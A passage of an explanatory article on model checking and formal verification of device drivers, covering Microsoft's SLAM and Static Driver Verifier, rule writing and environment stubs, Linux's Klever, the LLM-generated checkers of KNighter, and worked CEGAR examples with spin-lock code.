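# Model checking and formal verification of device drivers and operating systems, and what they offer learned systems

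## Device drivers and the tools that check them

Model checking and formal verification analyse a program's code to show that it obeys precisely stated rules, whereas testing shows only how the program behaved in the runs that were tried. Engineers first used model checking on hardware and communication protocols. In 2000, researchers at Microsoft applied it to device drivers, the programs through which Windows operates disks, network cards and other equipment. Other groups have since written machine-checked proofs for entire operating-system kernels. Researchers also apply such methods to neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training rather than from code a programmer wrote.

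### Kernels and drivers

The kernel is the core of an operating system. It allocates memory and processor time and has full access to the machine. A driver is code that lets the operating system use a device or extends the kernel in some other way, as antivirus file filters do. Some drivers run in user mode, the restricted processor mode used for ordinary applications. Most run in kernel mode because they are most efficient there, as Ball, Cook and colleagues explained in *SLAM and Static Driver Verifier* (2004).

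Kernel-mode drivers are not isolated from one another or from the kernel. Windows gives each application a private range of memory addresses, so one application's crash doesn't affect the others. All kernel-mode code shares a single range, according to Microsoft's *User mode and kernel mode*, so a driver that writes to the wrong address can overwrite data that belongs to another driver or to the kernel. When Windows detects this kind of error, it deliberately halts the machine with a blue screen, which programmers call a bug check. According to Microsoft's *Blue screen data*, it halts because continuing to run could corrupt data or compromise security.

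Much of this code comes from outside Microsoft, because PC makers use parts from many companies and the company that makes a part usually writes its driver. In *A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM* (2011), Ball, Levin and Rajamani wrote that Microsoft relies on this arrangement and asks vendors for evidence that their devices and drivers perform acceptably. In 2004 a Windows CD held about 500 drivers, while crash reports from customers' machines showed orders of magnitude more in use. Driver developers had to master an interface of over 800 kernel functions, which Ball and colleagues described as "just plain hard", and users who saw a crash blamed Windows. Microsoft's analysis in *Advanced troubleshooting for stop or blue screen errors* attributes 70% of blue screens to third-party driver code and 5% to Microsoft code. Those shares depend on how much driver code outsiders write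 as well as on its quality.

### A lock that stays held

Two processors in one machine may handle requests for the same device at once. To stop them from changing shared data at the same time, a driver uses a spin lock. A processor that finds the lock taken loops, or "spins", until the holder releases it. Here is a simplified function with a mistake in it.

```c
KeAcquireSpinLock(&dev->lock, &oldIrql);
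buf = ExAllocatePool2(POOL_FLAG_NON_PAGED, size, TAG);
if (buf == NULL)
    return STATUS_INSUFFICIENT_RESOURCES;  /* lock still held */
AddToQueue(dev, buf);
KeReleaseSpinLock(&dev->lock, oldIrql);
return STATUS_SUCCESS;
```

A driver function takes a lock and then requests memory from the kernel. If the allocation fails, the function returns early without releasing the lock. The next processor that tries to take the lock loops forever, and the machine hangs or crashes, often at a point in the code far from the mistake.

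Ordinary tests rarely reach the faulty branch. A small request for memory almost never fails on a healthy test machine, so a tester can run the driver for weeks without entering that branch. Testers can't try every path either, because twenty independent if-statements in a row give about a million of them. A lock left held behind a long series of conditionals may also be difficult to see in a code review, as a Microsoft engineer noted in *Example of how the Annotations in WDM.H and OACR catch a bug*.

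Before a tool can look for the mistake, it needs a specification, which is a precise statement of what a program must or must not do. A rule is a specification of one aspect of how a driver must use the kernel's functions. Microsoft's *SpinLock rule (wdm)* covers this defect by requiring a driver to release all spin locks before the end of its dispatch routine, the function that handles a request.

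This rule is a safety property, meaning that any violation shows in a finite run of the program. Here the run ends at the early return, and an engineer can use it as evidence of the violation. "Every request eventually completes" is not a safety property, because a request might still complete however long it has waited, so no finite run can refute it. Jhala and Majumdar's survey *Software Model Checking* describes a practical advantage of safety properties, which is that a tool can reduce any of them to whether a run can reach a particular line. For the lock, the tool adds a variable that records whether the driver holds it, and a jump to a line marked ERROR if the function returns while the variable is set. The driver obeys the rule exactly when no run reaches ERROR.

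A checker is sound if it never passes a program that violates the property, given the assumptions on which the checker works. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a tool that rejects every program is sound. But a sound checker can raise false alarms, which are reports of violations that cannot occur in the real program. Suppose a driver takes a lock only if x is greater than zero, and later releases it under the same condition. A checker that ignores x will report a path that releases the lock without taking it, though no value of x allows that path. A check can also run out of time or memory and give no verdict, which is called a non-result. In one large trial of Microsoft's model checker, the engineers stopped any check that had run for 20 minutes.

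### Five ways to look for it

Driver Verifier, a tool included in Windows since Windows 2000, checks drivers while they run. It intercepts a driver's calls to common kernel functions and substitutes versions that check for errors, as Microsoft's *Static and Dynamic Verification Tools* describes. When it detects a violation, it stops the computer with a bug check, so Microsoft's *Driver Verifier* restricts its use to machines for testing and debugging. Its low-resources simulation option can expose the unreleased lock by making kernel functions fail deliberately, so that a request for memory can fail even when plenty is available. If a test runs this function and the relevant call fails, the driver returns with the lock held, and the machine halts with a code that identifies the violated rule. False alarms are rare because the tool reports violations that have actually happened.

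Driver Verifier misses bugs in code that the test run doesn't execute. OSR, a consulting and training firm for Windows driver developers, warned that many drivers call the kernel through a framework library, and that Driver Verifier checks few of these calls unless the tester also enables it for the library. The tool also changes how the system behaves, so OSR advised testing without it too. It only works when switched on, and OSR described a vendor who told a customer to turn it off after hearing that it had exposed a bug in the vendor's driver.

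GitHub's CodeQL examines source code without running it. It stores the program as a database of functions, calls and conditions, and an engineer finds defects by writing queries against that database. A query for our lock defect would search for every function that acquires a spin lock and can reach a return statement without releasing it. GitHub publishes a query of this type for Java, *Unreleased lock*, and rates its precision as medium. No query in the suites that Microsoft lists for certifying Windows drivers has a name that refers to an unreleased lock. Several deal with the processor's interrupt level, which rises when a driver takes a spin lock, and these may catch some cases indirectly. When Microsoft announced its move to CodeQL, a member of its driver-kit team wrote in the discussion under the *SDV Deprecation Announcement* that the company had no queries yet for locking annotations,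 the notes in code that state which locks a function needs or changes. A driver with our defect could well pass the CodeQL checks because they lack a query for it, not because of a fault in the engine.

Static Driver Verifier (SDV) was Microsoft's packaged model checker for drivers. It analyzed a driver's source code without running it. SDV combined the code with a rule and an environment model, which is simplified code that stands in for the rest of Windows, and explored every path through a simplified version of the whole. In the environment model, a kernel function that can succeed or fail usually becomes a free choice between its possible results. If the stand-in for the memory request can return failure, the faulty branch is as easy to reach as the normal one, and SDV reports a counterexample, which is a step-by-step run from the start of the request to the return with the lock held.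 The developer had to supply little more than the driver's build script, since Microsoft had written the rules and the model. Ball, Levin and Rajamani acknowledged that SDV's engine treated a driver as sequential, ignoring what another processor might do in the middle of a function, and that it could not handle programs of hundreds of thousands of lines. They also reported that in practice it failed to prove properties that depend on the shape of linked data structures in memory. The lock rule suits SDV well because it depends on the order of calls and branches and hardly at all on data.

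Bounded model checking also analyzes code without running it, but only to a limited depth. CBMC, a bounded model checker for C programs, copies the body of each loop a fixed number of times and translates the result into a logical formula that has a solution exactly when some input leads to a violation within that bound. A program called a satisfiability solver then searches for a solution. For the function above, "buf is NULL and the lock is held on return" has an obvious solution, and any bound is sufficient because the function contains no loop. If the leak occurred only on the eleventh pass of a loop, a bound of ten would miss it. CBMC can also check that no loop exceeds the bound, and if that check succeeds too, the result covers every run of the analyzed code.

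Formal proof requires the most work from its user. An engineer states what each function must achieve and builds a mathematical argument that the code achieves it, while a computer checks every step. An attempt to prove that our function always returns with the lock free would fail at the early return, where the lock is still held. In 2004 Ball and colleagues called the old goal of proving programs fully correct "largely unrealized". The leading example since then is the machine-checked proof that the C code of seL4, a small kernel, meets its specification.

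| Kind of checking | What a pass means | What it can miss | What the user must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run-time testing (Driver Verifier) | No violation occurred in the runs that took place | Paths that the tests never took | A test machine and tests that exercise the driver |
| Query analysis (CodeQL) | No code matched the queries | Defects for which nobody wrote a query, or that fall outside its pattern | Code that builds, and queries for any further rules |
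| Model checking (SDV) | No path through the driver and the environment model breaks the rule | Interference between processors, and kernel behaviour absent from the model | Source code and build script |
| Bounded model checking (CBMC) | No violation exists within the bound | Violations that need more passes of a loop | The property, stand-ins for missing code, and a bound |
| Formal proof (seL4) | The code meets its specification on every run | Mistakes in the specification or in assumptions about hardware and compiler | A full specification, the proof, and much expert labour |

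Microsoft recommended that developers combine static and run-time tools. From Windows 8 onwards, Driver Verifier included rules that correspond to SDV's. If a test machine halted because a driver broke one of these rules, the developer could run SDV with the same rule to trace the cause in the source code.

### Why no tool settles every case

No tool can take any program and any rule and always correctly determine whether the program obeys the rule. The lock is enough to show this. Suppose a tool could always determine, in finite time, whether a given program can end with the lock held. A programmer could then write a program, Contrary, that takes the lock, runs a copy of the tool on Contrary's own text and does the opposite of what the tool predicts. The tool would be wrong whichever answer it gave. If it answered that Contrary can end with the lock held, Contrary would release the lock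 and stop. If it answered that Contrary cannot, Contrary would stop with the lock held.

Alan Turing published the first argument of this kind in 1936. It follows that the question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly for every program.

Real computers have finite memory, so a tool could in principle try every state, but there are usually far too many. Ten 32-bit variables have 2³²⁰ possible combinations of values, about 10⁹⁶, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Researchers call this exponential growth in the number of states "state explosion". But Jhala and Majumdar also stressed that a problem that is hard in general may be manageable in the cases people care about. Drivers are a promising case because most have under 100,000 lines and most rules about them concern the order of calls.

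A checker therefore has to give up at least some automation, completeness or generality. The seL4 verification gives up automation, because people guide the proof. Driver Verifier, CodeQL and CBMC give up completeness, which means a correct verdict on every program, because they pass some programs that contain violations. A tool can also give up generality by handling only certain programs or certain rules. SLAM, the engine inside SDV, gives up some generality and some completeness to stay automatic. It translates a C program into a Boolean program, which has the same branches, loops and function calls but only variables that are true or false. Whether a run of a Boolean program can reach a given line is decidable. The translation keeps every behaviour of the original and adds others, so a pass also holds for the real driver, but a violation may come from an added behaviour. In that case,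 SLAM adds detail to the Boolean program and tries again, and this process may never end.

### From SLAM to CodeQL

The main dates in Microsoft's use of model checking on drivers are these:

- **January 2000:** Thomas Ball and Sriram Rajamani of Microsoft Research publish the report that contains SLAM's basic algorithms.
- **March 2001:** SLAM finds its first bug in a real driver, the one for floppy disks.
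- **September 2002:** Microsoft releases SDV 1.0 to its own staff.
- **November 2003:** Outside developers try SDV 1.3 on their own drivers at a Microsoft conference.
- **2009:** Microsoft releases SDV 2.0 with Windows 7.
- **2011:** Ball and Rajamani receive the award of the Computer Aided Verification conference for SLAM and SDV, as Microsoft Research records.
- **October 2023:** Microsoft releases the driver kit to which its *Static Driver Verifier Concepts* still directs anyone who wants to run SDV.
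- **2024:** Microsoft leaves SDV out of the driver kit for Windows 24H2 and makes CodeQL its primary static analysis tool for drivers.

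## Writing the rules and modelling the operating system

Microsoft's engineers wrote SDV's rules and environment model by hand, and the results depended heavily on how well they did it. In *Thorough Static Analysis of Device Drivers* (2006), Ball, Bounimova and colleagues traced most of SDV's false alarms to mistakes in the rules or the model, and only a few to the analysis engine.

### A rule as a small automaton

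A C compiler checks a little of how a driver uses the kernel. A header file declares the number and types of each kernel function's arguments, and the compiler rejects calls that don't match. The header doesn't include rules about the order of calls, such as the requirement that a driver take a lock before releasing it. Ball and Rajamani (2001) pointed out in *SLIC* that programmers typically found such requirements only in the documentation. They designed SLIC, the Specification Language for Interface Checking, so that engineers could write rules that a tool can check, covering the permitted order of calls and limits on the values passed in them. In a paper on the checker itself, Ball and Rajamani (2001) stressed that the driver's code needs no annotations, so the user writes only the rule.

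A SLIC rule looks like C and has three parts. State variables record what has happened so far. Event handlers update the state variables or signal an error when the driver calls a particular kernel function or when that function returns. Bindings tie the rule to a particular object, such as one lock among several. The spin-lock rule below combines the version in the 2006 paper with a final check from Ball, Bounimova and colleagues' slides on an academic release of SDV, *The Static Driver Verifier Research Platform*.

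```
state {
    enum { Unlocked, Locked } s = Unlocked;  /* the rule's own record */
} watch KeAcquireSpinLock.$1;                /* one record per lock */

KeAcquireSpinLock.return [guard $1] {        /* driver has taken the lock */
    if (s == Locked) error;                  /* it already held it */
    else s = Locked;
}

KeReleaseSpinLock.return [guard $1] {        /* driver has released the lock */
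    if (s == Unlocked) error;                /* it did not hold it */
    else s = Unlocked;
}

RunDispatchFunction.exit {                   /* dispatch routine has ended */
    if (s == Locked) error;                  /* lock still held */
}
```

The rule describes an automaton, a machine that is always in one of a fixed number of states and changes state when certain events occur. This one has two states, and each cell of the table gives its response to an event.

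| Current state | Driver acquires the lock | Driver releases the lock | Dispatch routine ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlocked | Move to Locked | Error | No change |
| Locked | Error | Move to Unlocked | Error |

In the earlier example, the driver function returns early when its request for memory fails. The automaton starts in Unlocked and moves to Locked when the function takes the lock. The failed memory request isn't an event in this rule, so the automaton stays in Locked. Then the function returns, the dispatch routine ends with the automaton still in Locked, and the last handler signals an error.

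The simplified rule in the 2006 paper has handlers only for acquiring and releasing. It would pass this run, because one acquisition with no release after it doesn't break the alternation of the two calls. The rule catches the defect only if it also checks the state at the end of the routine, so leaving out a few lines can hide a whole class of bugs.

The bindings matter when a driver has more than one lock. Suppose a driver correctly takes lock A, then lock B, and releases both. A rule with a single state variable would move to Locked when the driver takes A and report a false error when it takes B. In the code above, `$1` is the function's first argument, the address of the lock. The `watch` line makes SDV track a separate copy of the automaton for each address, and the `guard` annotations direct each event to the right copy.

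SDV compiles the handlers into C functions and inserts calls to them in the driver. The handlers can read the values that the driver passes to the kernel but can't change them, so the added code doesn't alter the driver's behaviour. If the driver contains none of the calls that could lead to an error, SDV reports that the rule doesn't apply.

Many other rules have the same form. One forbids a driver from completing the same request twice. Completing a request frees the memory that holds it, and the kernel may then give that memory to another thread, so a second completion can corrupt unrelated data. This rule needs only one true-or-false variable, which becomes true at the first completion. Other rules require a driver to mark a request as pending before placing it in a queue, or forbid certain kernel calls when the user has just unplugged the device. Such rules can be short because each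 relevant action is a call to a named kernel function, whereas a neural network has no such calls inside it for an engineer to attach a rule to.

None of the rules describes what a particular driver is meant to do. Ball and colleagues noted in 2006 that SDV checked only whether a driver used the kernel's functions properly, not whether it did anything useful. A disk driver could write the wrong data and still pass every rule.

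### Debugging the rules

Rules, like drivers, can contain mistakes. The SDV team drafted its rules from the documentation and the advice of experts on each driver interface. According to *A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM*, the engineers then tested each rule on drivers in which they had planted bugs. Next they ran it on real Windows drivers, discussed the reported violations with the drivers' owners and the interface experts, and revised the rule.

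When a rule reports no defects, either the drivers obey it or the rule doesn't work. In a trial on 126 drivers, 40 of SDV's 60 rules accounted for all the reported defects. The other 20 reported none, but Ball and colleagues knew that these rules could detect violations because the rules had caught deliberately inserted bugs.

Real drivers exposed the opposite problem, which was that some rules forbade correct code. The rules for power management and for plug and play, the mechanism by which devices come and go while Windows runs, were especially hard to get right. Kernel experts often disagreed about subtle points, so part of the work was to settle what the interface required. The team would write a rule, show the experts the violations that SDV found, refine the rule if the violations were false, and repeat. This took "a tremendous amount of time and energy", and the first sixty or so rules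 took more than three years.

The effort was worthwhile because so many drivers use the same interface. Ball and colleagues had noted in 2004 that the effort specifications require is one of the main obstacles to formal methods, and that a widely used interface spreads this effort over all the programs that use it. An engineer who writes the spin-lock rule once can check it on thousands of drivers.

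### Who wrote them

While the SDV team was still writing the rules itself, a senior manager remarked, "It takes a Ph.D. to develop API rules." (An API, or application programming interface, is the set of functions that one piece of software offers to another.) In 2007 the team wrote guidelines for developing rules and environment models, and passed the work to two software engineers with backgrounds far from formal verification. The engineers succeeded and taught others. The groups responsible for various driver interfaces then gave the task to summer interns. *A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM* reports that every intern wrote rules that found true bugs in real drivers.

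SDV 2.0 had more than 210 rules, of which verification experts wrote 60. Software engineers and interns without experience in formal verification wrote the other 150 or modified them from earlier drafts. The article doesn't give a count for each, so the experts may have contributed to more than 60. Still, the non-specialists worked on enough of the rules to show that people without specialist training could learn the work, at least with guidelines and a finished checker to test their rules on.

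The article gives a total of more than 210 rules in one passage, but the counts it lists in another add up to 204. These are 74 rules for the Windows Driver Model (WDM), the basic driver interface, 94 for the newer Windows Driver Framework (WDF), and 36 for NDIS, the interface for network drivers. The article doesn't explain the difference. By 2011 SDV had more than 470 rules. Unusually, the team wrote the WDF rules while the interface was still being designed, when its designers could change functions that were hard to specify.

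### Closing the driver with a harness and stubs

An ordinary C program starts at a function called main, and a checker can follow its execution from there. A driver has no main function and is instead a collection of entry points, which are functions the kernel calls on events such as when the system loads the driver, a program sends a request, or the device signals an interrupt. The driver also calls kernel functions, whose source code isn't part of the driver. A checker therefore can't determine from the driver alone where execution starts or what happens in those calls.

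The SDV team built a complete program around the driver by adding a harness and stubs. The harness is a main function that calls the driver's entry points. The stubs are simplified versions of the kernel functions that the driver calls.

SDV's simpler harness calls one of the driver's entry points, and the checker explores every possible choice. It also allows any input and any initial state for the driver's data. Ball and colleagues pointed out that a pass under this harness is a strong result because it doesn't depend on what the driver or the system did beforehand.

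Starting from those initial states causes false alarms, because a driver may never reach some of them in practice. For example, a read routine may rely on a buffer that the driver always sets up when the device starts. If the harness calls the routine directly, the buffer may be missing, and the checker can report a failure that could never happen. For rules that depend on such history, SDV used a longer harness that loaded the driver, added the device, started it, called one of the other entry points, removed the device and unloaded the driver. This harness caused fewer false alarms but lengthened the analysis. It still covered only some orders of events, because trying every sequence of entry points would have taken too long.

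A stub should allow everything the real function can do, and may allow more. SDV's stub for `IoAllocateAdapterChannel`, which drivers call before certain data transfers, nondeterministically returns either success or a code for insufficient resources. For functions that return the address of a newly allocated object, the harness creates a small set of objects in advance and the stub returns the address of one of them.

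Ball and colleagues called this environment model "quite hostile" to the driver, since any kernel call that can fail may do so.

### Two mistakes in a stub

The slides on the research platform contain an example small enough to follow completely. A driver's read routine takes a lock and copies 512 bytes with a function called `CustomMemMove`. If the copy succeeds, the routine releases the lock and returns. If the copy fails, it returns at once and leaves the lock held. A correct stub for the copying function looks like this:

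```c
CUSTOM_STATUS CustomMemMove(char *dst, char *src, int bytes)
{
    if (SdvMakeChoice() == 0)        /* an unknown integer */
        return CUSTOM_STATUS_SUCCESS;
    return CUSTOM_STATUS_UNSUCCESSFUL;
}
```

The stub copies nothing, because the lock rule doesn't depend on the data. `SdvMakeChoice` returns an integer that could have any value, so the checker explores both of the stub's results. With the second result, the routine returns early while still holding the lock, which violates the rule, and SDV reports the defect.

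Now suppose the person who wrote the stub forgot that copying can fail, and made the whole body `return CUSTOM_STATUS_SUCCESS;`. The driver's test for failure is then never true, so no run of the combined program enters the faulty branch. The checker explores every path and correctly finds no violation in the program it was given, so the developer sees the same "pass" that a correct driver would receive. On a real machine the copy can fail, and the driver then enters the faulty branch. The checker is still sound given its assumptions, but those include the accuracy of the stub.

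A stub can also allow too much. Suppose that the developer has repaired the driver so that it releases the lock in both cases:

```c
status = CustomMemMove(irp->buffer, DriverData.buffer, 512);
switch (status) {
case CUSTOM_STATUS_SUCCESS:
case CUSTOM_STATUS_UNSUCCESSFUL:
    CustomReleaseLock(&DriverData.Lock);
}
return status;
```

The real function returns only these two values, so the driver always releases the lock. But if the body of the stub is `return SdvMakeChoice();`, the checker also considers other return values, such as 7. Neither case matches, the driver returns with the lock held, and SDV reports a violation that can't occur. SLAM's refinement eliminates only runs that are impossible in the C program. That program includes the stub, which can return 7, so the false alarm remains until someone corrects the stub.

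| What the stub can return | Result for the faulty driver | Result for the repaired driver |
|---|---|---|
| Success or failure | Reports the defect | Pass |
| Success only | Pass, and the defect stays hidden | Pass |
| Any integer | Reports the defect | False alarm |

The SDV team's false alarms were often subtler. The team kept its model of the kernel as simple as the rules allowed, and sometimes left out a connection between two calls. For example, if a stub for reading the processor's interrupt level generated a new value on each call, a driver that read the level twice in a row could get two different answers even though nothing had changed the level. When the team noticed one of these false alarms, it added the missing detail to the model.

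A developer who investigates a false alarm will eventually find the fault in the stub, but a missed defect produces no report to investigate. Engineers who correct only the faults that false alarms reveal will therefore tend to make their stubs allow fewer behaviours, and each such change may exclude something the kernel really does. Deliberately inserting bugs offers some protection, because the checker's failure to report one indicates a fault in the rule or the model.

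### Linux and its changing interfaces

Microsoft owned the interface it was modelling, whereas thousands of developers contribute to Linux's internal interfaces, which change from version to version. *Klever* (Zakharov, Novikov and Shchepetkov, 2023) reports that in the year before Linux 5.7.7, developers added 2.6 million lines to a code base of 27 million and deleted 1.2 million. A model written by hand for one version soon stops matching the kernel, as happened with the model in DDVerify, an academic checker for Linux drivers.

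The Institute for System Programming of the Russian Academy of Sciences therefore tried to generate environment models automatically in its Linux Driver Verification programme. Zakharov, Mutilin and colleagues explained the approach in *Generating environment model for Linux device drivers*, using a small USB networking driver as an example. When the kernel loads this driver, it calls an initialisation function, which registers a structure containing the addresses of two handlers, `probe` and `disconnect`. The kernel calls `probe` when a matching device appears and `disconnect` when the device goes away.

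The generated model first calls the initialisation function. If that succeeds, the model enters a loop, so devices can come and go any number of times. On each pass it chooses freely among the allowed actions, which depend on whether `probe` has succeeded. The variable `busy` records this. The model can call `disconnect` only when `busy` is set, and can call `probe` or unload the driver only when it isn't. Without this variable, the checker would also explore runs in which a device is removed before it has appeared.

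The generator finds the initialisation function, the structures and the registrations in the driver's source code. For each kind of structure, it looks for a handwritten specification of the order in which the kernel calls the handlers. If there is none, it chooses a general pattern and adapts it. It describes each group of handlers as a process that exchanges signals with the others, using a notation based on Robin Milner's theory of communicating processes, and then translates the description into C.

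This reduced the manual work but didn't remove it. Zakharov and colleagues estimated that the kernel had about two hundred kinds of driver structure, and they had written specifications for 15. They ran the new generator and an older one, which called each handler at most once, on 2,672 drivers from a test release of Linux 3.8. The new models removed fewer false alarms than the team had expected, partly because other components failed and partly because proving a driver correct takes more time and memory than finding an error in it. The checker no longer reached a verdict for some drivers. In a fifth of those cases it ran out of time or memory, because some of the new models were large and complicated.

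Klever, the institute's later framework, handles the whole process from dividing up the kernel to reviewing the results. It splits the code into fragments, typically one loadable module each, and Linux has roughly 5,000 such modules. A smaller fragment takes less computation to check, but more of the functions it calls lie outside it and need models. Klever can instead add to the fragment the files that define those functions. It identifies each module's files from the commands that build the kernel, so nobody has to update the file lists by hand for every version.

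Engineers can write Klever's environment models in C or in a specialised language that keeps them separate from any particular driver's code. Zakharov and colleagues judged that the specialised language saves effort when many fragments have a similar design, as drivers do, but takes about as much effort as C when a program's parts are all different. They also found that a rough model is good enough for finding bugs, but that a guarantee requires an accurate one.

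A study of the kernel's TTY subsystem, which handles terminals, suggests how much the models matter. Zakharov and Novikov (2017), in *Incremental development of environment model and requirement specifications*, developed specifications for it step by step, raising function coverage from 5% to 83% and finding seven bugs in the modules they checked. At 5%, a pass would have revealed almost nothing about the subsystem, because the analysis missed nearly all its functions. Measuring coverage can therefore expose large gaps in a model that a list of passes wouldn't show, though it can't show whether each stub returns the right values.

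ISP RAS reports that Klever's existing models reach more than 50% code coverage for Linux drivers and subsystems. The false alarm rate ranges from 0% to 80%, depending on the requirement. Users are expected to lower it by correcting the specifications and writing more of them. Zakharov proposed doing the same in a Google Summer of Code project for the Linux Foundation (*Environment model specifications for more bugs to reveal*).

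### Checkers written by language models

In all these projects, people who understood the interface wrote the rules. *KNighter* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gave much of this work to a large language model. The system starts from a patch, a developer's recorded fix for a bug in Linux, and produces a checker that searches the rest of the kernel for similar bugs. Linux has more than 30 million lines, so having a language model read the whole kernel would have been too expensive, while an ordinary checker, once written, needs only processor time.

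KNighter writes its checkers for the Clang Static Analyzer, an open-source tool that follows paths through C code. Like SLIC rules, these checkers keep state, update it when certain events occur, and track each object separately. One patch fixed a driver that used the pointer returned by `devm_kzalloc` without testing it. This function allocates memory for a driver and returns a null pointer if it fails. KNighter used the patch to produce a checker that marks newly allocated memory as unchecked, changes the mark when the code tests the pointer, and warns if the code uses memory that is still unchecked.

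The checker found three new bugs of this kind. Smatch, an established Linux checker with handwritten rules, had missed them because it had no record that `devm_kzalloc` can fail. A stub that always returns success also leaves out the possibility of failure.

The language model first describes the bug pattern, then plans a way to detect it and writes the checker. If the code doesn't compile, the model gets up to five attempts to repair it. KNighter then validates the checker by running it on the affected files from before and after the patch. The checker is valid if it gives fewer warnings after the patch than before, and fewer than 50 after it. The original bug has the same role as the inserted bugs in Microsoft's tests. The condition is lenient, since a checker that gave 50 warnings before the patch and 49 after it would pass.

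A second phase deals with false alarms. KNighter runs each valid checker on the whole kernel, and the language model reviews a sample of five warnings. KNighter accepts a checker that produces fewer than 20 warnings in total or has at most one false alarm in the sample. Otherwise the model revises the checker, up to three times. A revised checker must drop the false alarms and still distinguish the original bug from its fix. In one case, the checker missed a null-pointer test because the programmer had wrapped it in `unlikely()`, a hint to the compiler that the condition is rarely true.

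The researchers tried KNighter on 61 patches covering ten types of bug. It produced valid checkers for 39 of them, and 37 of these checkers met the standard for false alarms, including 11 that had to be revised first. Sixteen of the 37 reported no bugs. The language model sorted through the warnings from the other 21 and labelled 90 as bugs. The researchers checked these by hand and confirmed 61 of the 90, so 32.2% were false alarms.

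That figure includes the benefit of the sorting. In a separate sample of 79 warnings from the valid checkers, seven were real bugs. The model labelled all seven correctly but also labelled 22 false alarms as bugs. Seven real bugs are too few to estimate reliably how often the model would discard one.

In total, KNighter's checkers found 92 new bugs, 62 of them in the kernel's driver code. Thirty of the 92 came from an extra set of 100 patches the researchers had collected for null-pointer errors. The bugs had been in the kernel for 4.3 years on average. Developers had confirmed 77 and fixed 57, and 16 had entries in the public CVE catalogue of security vulnerabilities. Smatch reported none of the confirmed bugs that the researchers included in their comparison.

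Generating KNighter's checkers with o3-mini, a small OpenAI model, cost about $0.24 per patch, although the researchers had also spent about 40 hours writing three example checkers for the model to imitate. SDV's first sixty rules took years. But an SDV rule was meant to cover every violation of a requirement, and the team built an environment model so that a pass would be meaningful evidence that a driver met it. A KNighter checker looks for mistakes similar to one past mistake, so code that it passes may still violate the same requirement in a different form.

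KNighter produced no valid checker for 22 of the patches. In 13 of these cases the model analysed the bug correctly and made a reasonable plan but wrote the checker incorrectly. KNighter did poorly on buffer overflows, where a program writes past the end of a block of memory, and on code that uses memory after freeing it. On a smaller set of 20 patches, it produced 12 valid checkers with o3-mini, 11 each with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, and four with Gemini 2 Flash. Gemini 2 Flash often failed because it called functions that the Clang analyser doesn't have. These failure rates are for models from early 2025 or before.

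Other researchers have automated the writing of specifications and used existing analysers to do the checking. Yang and colleagues cite Seal, a 2025 system that infers specifications for Linux interfaces from security patches, and IRIS, which asks a language model to specify how outside functions handle untrusted data. Yang and colleagues wanted to compare KNighter with Seal but couldn't, because Seal's public version depended on private commercial tools and didn't work with recent Linux kernels.

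## Running a model checker on driver code

Once the rule, harness and stubs are in place, SLAM searches a Boolean program instead of the driver's C code, and adds detail whenever it finds a violation that the C code can't produce. This method is called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR). Edmund Clarke and colleagues automated it for hardware while Ball and Rajamani were automating it for C. *A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM* explains that C programs are harder to handle because they have pointers, function calls nested to any depth and no fixed limit on the number of states.

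### The CEGAR loop

SLAM works in five steps:

1. SLAM inserts calls to the rule's event handlers into the driver, so that any violation leads to a single error line.
2. SLAM translates the combined program into a Boolean program. Each variable in it stands for a predicate, which is a true-or-false statement about the C program, such as `state == Locked`. The first predicates come from the rule.
3. A component called Bebop explores every state that the Boolean program can reach. If none of them is at the error line, the driver obeys the rule and SLAM stops.
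4. If Bebop finds a path to the error line, SLAM follows the same path through the C program and collects the conditions that the path places on the driver's inputs. If a theorem prover finds values that meet all the conditions, SLAM reports the path as a counterexample.
5. If no values meet them, the path is impossible. SLAM extracts the predicates that make the conditions contradictory, adds them to its list and translates the program again.

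The translation in the second step is called predicate abstraction. It removes statements that can't affect any predicate on the list. If a branch depends on something the predicates don't cover, the Boolean program may take either path.

### A lock taken only when x is positive

The SLAM article works through the earlier example of a lock that a driver takes and releases under the same condition. This is a simplified version:

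```c
KeInitializeSpinLock(&lock);
if (x > 0)
    KeAcquireSpinLock(&lock, &oldIrql);
count = count + 1;
devicebuffer[count] = localbuffer[count];
if (x > 0)
    KeReleaseSpinLock(&lock, oldIrql);
```

The code is correct, since nothing changes x between the two tests. The rule in this example forbids taking a lock that the driver already holds and releasing one that it doesn't hold. SLAM therefore starts with one predicate, `state == Locked`, and produces a Boolean program like this, where an asterisk marks a free choice:

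```
locked = false;                                   /* state == Locked */
if (*) { if (locked) error;  locked = true;  }    /* acquire */
skip;                                             /* count, buffers */
if (*) { if (!locked) error; locked = false; }    /* release */
```

It contains neither x nor the buffers. The two free choices give four paths, but the C program can follow only two of them.

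| First test | Second test | Effect in the Boolean program | Possible in the C program |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | Takes the lock and releases it | Yes, if x > 0 |
| True | False | Takes the lock and keeps it | No |
| False | True | Releases a lock it doesn't hold: error | No |
| False | False | Never touches the lock | Yes, if x ≤ 0 |

Bebop finds the path in the third row and returns it as a possible violation. SLAM then follows this path through the C code. To skip the acquisition, x > 0 must be false. To reach the release, x > 0 must be true. The formula "not (x > 0) and (x > 0)" has no solution, so no run of the driver takes this path. SLAM adds x > 0 to its predicates and translates the program a second time:

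```
positive = *;                                     /* x > 0 */
locked = false;                                   /* state == Locked */
if (positive) { if (locked) error;  locked = true;  }
skip;
if (positive) { if (!locked) error; locked = false; }
```

The value of x is still unknown, so `positive` may start as true or false, but both tests now give the same answer. The program takes and releases the lock if `positive` is true, and does neither if it is false. Bebop finds no other paths and neither of these reaches the error, so SLAM has proved that the fragment obeys the rule. The proof needed one fact about x and no information about `count` or the buffers.

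Suppose the driver subtracts one from x between the two tests, and the rule also requires the lock to be free at the end. The path that takes the lock and skips the release then has the conditions x > 0 and not (x − 1 > 0). Both hold when x = 1, so SLAM would now report a real defect, along with the path that leads to it.

### A proof about a loop

Ball and Rajamani (2001), in *Automatically Validating Temporal Safety Properties of Interfaces*, used a harder example from a real driver for a PCI device. The driver empties a queue of requests. Stripped of detail, the code is:

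```c
do {
    KeAcquireSpinLock(&lock);
    nPacketsOld = nPackets;
    request = FirstInQueue();
    if (request) {
        KeReleaseSpinLock(&lock);
        Process(request);
        nPackets++;
    }
} while (nPackets != nPacketsOld);
KeReleaseSpinLock(&lock);
```

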